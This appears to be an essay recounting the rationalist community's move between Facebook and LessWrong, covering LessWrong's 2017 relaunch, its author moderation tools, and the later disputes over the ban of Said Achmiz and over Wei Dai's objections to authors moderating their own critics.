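One member offered to move to Phoenix if 75 rationalists and like-minded people committed to moving there that year. This pledge was better designed than the one about Facebook because it specified how many people had to sign, who counted, where they would go and by when.

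### Whether Facebook was good enough

Some members thought users weren't trapped on Facebook. One argued that Facebook must be good enough, because people had hundreds of alternatives and would have left if any were sufficiently better. This member disliked chat services such as Discord, which demanded attention in a way that Facebook did not.

An opponent replied that the same reasoning would justify every bad arrangement that lasts. For example, scientists kept using p-values, a standard statistical measure, although the opponent believed they had led to many results that nobody could reproduce. Said Achmiz, who had argued in the same discussion about where Yudkowsky should host his posts, added that people who already use Facebook continue by default, so their staying shows only that the site has not become bad enough to make them leave.

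Achmiz was right that people staying on Facebook proves little, since they would stay whether it was the best choice or a trap. A third member asked, more usefully, whether any existing site would make everyone better off if they all switched together. This member had looked at open-source imitations of Facebook and found them quite bad.

The best evidence comes from the attempts to switch platforms that *On Social Spaces* describes. Its author persuaded a number of rationalists on Tumblr to try a social network called Diaspora (unrelated to the community's own use of the word). They signed up and some posted, but they soon went back because the site was buggy and lacked features they wanted. An attempt to move to the messaging service Signal ended after a party chat of perhaps 20 to 30 people flooded them with security notices and repeated messages. Yet most of the author's close friends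 moved to the messaging service Telegram without any formal pledge. They tried it for its custom stickers and stayed because it worked well.

The blogger concluded that people will switch to something really better, but that each failed attempt makes them less willing to try the next. These are one person's recollections, and a group of friends can change messaging services more easily than a whole community can change where it talks. Still, the people who tried Diaspora moved there together but did not stay.

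Most members also had reasons to use Facebook that were unrelated to rationalists. Suppose each person in the earlier example gets another 60 points from relatives and old friends who will never leave. Facebook is then worth 160 points, so leaving it for the new forum, worth 150, would be a mistake even if everyone left together. But they could keep their accounts for family and move only the group's discussion, for a total of 210. This is better than staying as long as the inconvenience of checking a second site is less than 50 points.

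## How LessWrong tried to win writers back, 2016–2026

Salamon's 2016 appeal for a shared conversation brought some former LessWrong writers back for a week or two. About a month later Raemon, a member who went on to help run the site, reviewed the results in *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*. He liked having so many of the community's posts in one place, but he found the new ones less inspiring than those of the first week, and the comments discouraged him. He wrote that great conversations started easily on Facebook, where the owner of a page could delete comments once somebody became annoying. One option he considered was to keep LessWrong for the big ideas and let people work out the details somewhere more casual.

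Members who replied disagreed about what was wrong. Several wanted downvoting restored. One asked people to upvote nearly every worthwhile comment, because writing felt pointless when nobody seemed to care. A second member objected that points given to everyone would soon mean nothing. Another thought writers had already solved the problem by leaving for "walled gardens on rationalist Facebook".

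### The relaunch

In *lightcone infrastructure*, a funding appeal for the organization that now runs LessWrong, Oliver Habryka wrote that the site was basically dead by 2016, with activity at about a quarter of its peak. He blamed outdated software and a lack of dedicated moderators. In 2017 he decided to rebuild the site.

Vaniver, who was also working on the project, had told members that the old code was so bad that starting from a new codebase would be easier. His optimistic guess was two weeks of preparation and another week to move the database. The new site opened for public testing in September 2017. Members later voted to adopt it, with Habryka in charge, rather than close LessWrong and keep it as an archive.

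By February 2018 Raemon thought LessWrong had roughly succeeded in again becoming the place where things happened. But he still knew several people he respected who found it inhospitable and posted there grudgingly or not at all.

### What authors could now do

That month Habryka announced tools meant to change this, in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. Authors first had to choose one of three moderation styles. "Easy Going" authors promised to delete only obvious spam and trolling, "Norm Enforcing" authors would uphold particular rules, and "Reign of Terror" authors would delete anything they judged annoying or counterproductive. Authors could also add their own guidelines, which appeared above the comments and below the box for new comments.

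The author could then delete a comment and leave a public notice with a reason, or delete it without a trace, which also removed every reply beneath it. Either way, the site sent the commenter a private copy of the deleted text. An author could also ban someone from commenting on one post or on all the author's posts.

Authors needed 100 karma to moderate posts on their personal blogs, where they could write about anything, and 2,000 to moderate posts that staff had promoted to the front page. Habryka wanted good writers to feel safe, and he worried that promotion would feel like a punishment if they lost control of the discussion. Authors with between 100 and 2,000 karma still lost that control when their posts were promoted.

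One critic called these thresholds suspiciously convenient, since Yudkowsky qualified for the full set of powers and most other front-page writers did not. The critic thought LessWrong was probably right to trade a bad feature for more of Yudkowsky's writing, but should not pretend the decision was principled. Habryka acknowledged that Yudkowsky would only cross-post happily if he could delete comments, and that this had been a big consideration. He then went through the powers one by one:

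| Power | Yudkowsky's part | Habryka's own reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moderating posts on a personal blog | None: Habryka wanted it before they first discussed the new site | Authors could develop different cultures of discussion |
| Moderating posts on the front page | He did not request it | Staff could promote good posts without taking control from their authors |
| Deleting comments without a trace | He requested it | Spam and repeat offenders |

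Habryka's example of a repeat offender was a user who had left over 100 comments on a single post. Ordinary deletion would have left a visible stub for each one. He still expected the team would not have built traceless deletion in that form without Yudkowsky. Raemon wrote that they had built it first because Yudkowsky asked for it and they wanted him posting again quickly. Other authors had asked for it too.

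Said Achmiz objected to deletions and bans that nobody else could see, and proposed a public log of all of them. Habryka liked the idea and expected Yudkowsky to accept it. Another member worried that a log would help banned users evade their bans, and suggested delaying its entries. LessWrong built the log, so a reader who suspects an author of hiding criticism can check it, though most readers probably won't.

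### "Public Archipelago"

In *Meta-tations on Moderation* (2018), Raemon explained the reasoning behind the tools. He believed the community had made a lot of progress in the previous five years, but much of it had happened in places where outsiders could not follow. Facebook threads were hard to search and often private. Because some participants had blocked one another, a reader also could not easily tell what people had said or who had been able to see it.

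He would nevertheless have chosen to discuss his ideas on Facebook if he had not been working on LessWrong. He wanted to publish them on LessWrong, where he could format them properly, link to them and be fairly sure that many people had read them. But Facebook had few enough commenters to follow, and they felt like friends or at least allies. They shared enough of his assumptions to help improve an idea instead of arguing over whether it was worth discussing. LessWrong's commenters often attacked parts of a post that its argument did not depend on.

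He expected readers to answer that he just liked being agreed with, but he found that people on Facebook disagreed with him often, and more usefully, because they first tried to work out what he was aiming at. He credited this to a few people he deeply respected, one or two of whom would reliably turn up, and said the average Facebook commenter was not that great.

His second answer holds whether or not Facebook discussions are better. If people find private conversation easier and safer, they will keep talking in private, however bad this is for everyone else. A rule against deleting comments on LessWrong would therefore not give critics access to these discussions, because they would happen where critics could not comment.

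Raemon's solution adapted a thought experiment by Scott Alexander, in which factions are fighting over a country's laws when somebody discovers a chain of empty islands, and each faction sails off to found the society it wants. On LessWrong, each author would have an island and set its rules, but everybody could read what was said there. One author might admit only commenters who knew graduate-level mathematics, and another might delete any comment that did not justify the attention it took. A banned critic could reply in a separate post. Raemon admitted that people who read only the original might then think its claims were more widely accepted than they were. He promised that moderators would talk to authors who deleted all disagreement, and said they might take away those authors' powers.

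The tools reproduced only part of what he liked about Facebook. Someone who posts to a list of friends chooses the audience in advance, whereas a LessWrong author has to remove strangers one at a time after they arrive. The quality of his threads also depended, by Raemon's account, on one or two excellent critics, and deleting bad comments does nothing to bring them in.

### The dispute over Facebook's quality

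Achmiz had read rationalist Facebook threads on many subjects over several years, and he thought their reasoning and ideas were poor. A few threads had lowered his respect for prominent members of the community. He said that it would be catastrophic for LessWrong to become like those threads, and that enjoying such discussions reflected badly on people.

Another participant complained that the bar for commenting on Facebook was too low. Readers had to get through a dozen remarks like "Nice! Great idea!" to find the real conversation, and casual acquaintances interrupted serious arguments with insults and misreadings. LessWrong's bar seemed too high, but this participant thought that was the lesser problem.

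Raemon was describing threads among his own friends, and Achmiz could judge only the threads he could see. Both may have been right about what they read. Nobody else can check, because many of the threads were private.

Achmiz also argued that ideas get worse when authors are protected from criticism. As evidence, he claimed that Yudkowsky's writing had declined since 2007–2009, when Yudkowsky left up harsh comments on his essays and often answered them. Yudkowsky did, however, delete Caledonian's comments on Overcoming Bias. A reader who also preferred the older essays had a simpler explanation, that Yudkowsky had used his best ideas first and few writers can keep matching their greatest work. Either explanation could account for the decline, if there was one.

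Somebody else told Achmiz that he could not understand what authors went through, because he only wrote comments. He replied that he had high standards for what deserved a post and wished more people did. He considered criticism a contribution in itself, and thought the community had recently produced plenty of ideas without sorting the good from the bad.

### The ban on Achmiz

At first, LessWrong's effort to win writers back seemed to succeed. Yudkowsky had resumed posting before the tools existed, and he cross-posted three of his Facebook essays in the nine months after their release. But many authors still found the comments unpleasant, and several complained about Achmiz in particular.

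In June 2025 Habryka wrote that if he were an ordinary author he would almost certainly ban Achmiz from his posts, but that Achmiz was too useful elsewhere to ban from the whole site. Later that year he changed his mind, and *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025) announced a three-year ban. Habryka estimated that trying to change how Achmiz commented had taken around a hundred hours in almost every year since the relaunch.

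Habryka guessed that an author needs about five times as long to answer a critical comment acceptably as the critic needs to write it. By that estimate, ten critical comments that took six minutes each to write would take the author five hours to answer. The critic can stop at any point without embarrassment, while an author who stops replying appears to have no answer. He added that few people vote on replies deep in a thread, so a handful of very active members can make an author believe the whole site is hostile.

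Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz, replied in May 2026 with *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*. He argued that thorough criticism forces writers to get their arguments right, and that Habryka had not shown that Achmiz's objections were mistaken. He also thought the ban abandoned the archipelago, because authors who disliked Achmiz could already exclude him from their own posts while others went on talking to him.

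Davis also noticed a change in how Habryka justified his authority. In 2017, Habryka had endorsed Salamon's case for one place that everybody in the community reads. In 2025, he said he felt comfortable governing with few checks because people who disliked LessWrong could go elsewhere. Davis is right that these claims are in tension, because the better LessWrong succeeds as the community's single meeting place, the more a member loses by being banned.

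### Yudkowsky's answer to Wei Dai

In November 2025 an author banned Wei Dai, a longtime member who had described an early form of digital currency in 1998. Dai wrote about the experience, then asked Yudkowsky to reconsider his original request for the tools.

Yudkowsky answered that they had not drawn him back as he had hoped. "Even dealing with Twitter feels better than dealing with LW comments," he wrote. He said LessWrong's commenters put more work into more complicated misinterpretations of him, and other members visibly upvoted them. The last time he had wanted to publish something that belonged on LessWrong, he would have posted it there only if he could turn off all comments.

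Yudkowsky had not been deleting the comments he disliked, either, because he thought the audience would not sympathize and he did not want to waste the effort of people who might believe they were being dutiful. One reader confirmed the first worry, suspecting that many of these "misinterpretations" were reasonable questions. The reader recalled two exchanges in which Yudkowsky seemed to miss the other person's point at least as much as they missed his. Habryka agreed about one of them but thought the other showed LessWrong rewarding hostile misreadings.

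Another commenter had already offered an explanation that fits Yudkowsky's answer well. Strangers constantly arrive on Facebook and Twitter, and many behave badly, so people expect to see them blocked. LessWrong is a forum where the same few hundred people may have talked for over a decade, and members expect moderators to stay out of disputes they are part of. LessWrong had given Yudkowsky the same ability to block people that he used on Facebook, but its members still judged him by the rules of a forum. The commenter also observed that most writers successful enough to have their own blogs had not returned.

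### Whether authors should judge their own critics

Dai's main objection was that authors have a conflict of interest when deciding which critics to remove, because they are defending their own arguments and reputations. He added that the site's staff were likely to underestimate the harm, since few authors would dare to ban them.

He also doubted that the power did much good. Readers can already vote down comments they dislike, so deletion by the author adds something only when readers like the comment, which is when it looks most like censorship. Someone replied in one of these debates that LessWrong members almost never downvote comments, so votes don't reliably hide the bad ones.

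Habryka argued that authors know best what dealing with a particular person is like, and compared them to chief executives, who choose their own employees. Dai answered that a company's results suffer if its chief executive fires a good critic, whereas an author who removes good criticism may only look better. Habryka's practical argument is harder to dismiss. Someone has to moderate, he argued, and the site's staff cannot keep track of every pair of members who do not get along. If authors can't keep such people apart, the staff will end up banning more of them from the whole site. He believed this was already happening, because complaints about censorship made authors afraid to use their moderation tools.

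Dai proposed that staff approve each author's bans, or that members be able to hide people from their own view. Achmiz had suggested hiding earlier, and GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong that he helped develop, already had a button for it. Habryka thought hiding would be much worse. He said that people on Twitter aren't expected to have read the other replies, so a post there attracts a hundred copies of the same reply. He feared that LessWrong would lose the single thread that everybody follows.

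The argument resumed in 2026, and Dai asked why the tools were still worth so much trouble when Yudkowsky now wanted more and might never be satisfied. Habryka told him to stop invoking Yudkowsky as the reason they existed. He said that Yudkowsky had made good arguments for author moderation early in LessWrong's history, and that he himself had found them more convincing over time. This agrees with Habryka's 2018 account of the general policy. But his and Raemon's statements from that year also show that Yudkowsky's wishes determined which tool came first and influenced its design.

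Dai then asked whether money for more moderators would remove the need for authors to moderate. A participant replied that two valuable members may still be unable to stand each other, and a ban between them lets both stay. One of Habryka's colleagues told Dai that the team had explained itself many times, and suggested having an AI model gather the past discussions and predict Habryka's answers. Dai had already tried this with one thread, and the model's prediction was wrong. Another member doubted that a simple request would find even 90% of the relevant comments, although the debate was public.

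LessWrong still had author moderation in 2026. Yudkowsky still posted there occasionally, and in April a critic on another site mentioned a new post of his about violence against AI developers. He did much of his arguing on Twitter, which Habryka called a bad mistake because discussion there is short-lived and splits into bubbles. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky also still writes on Facebook. In his answer to Dai, he compared LessWrong only with Twitter.
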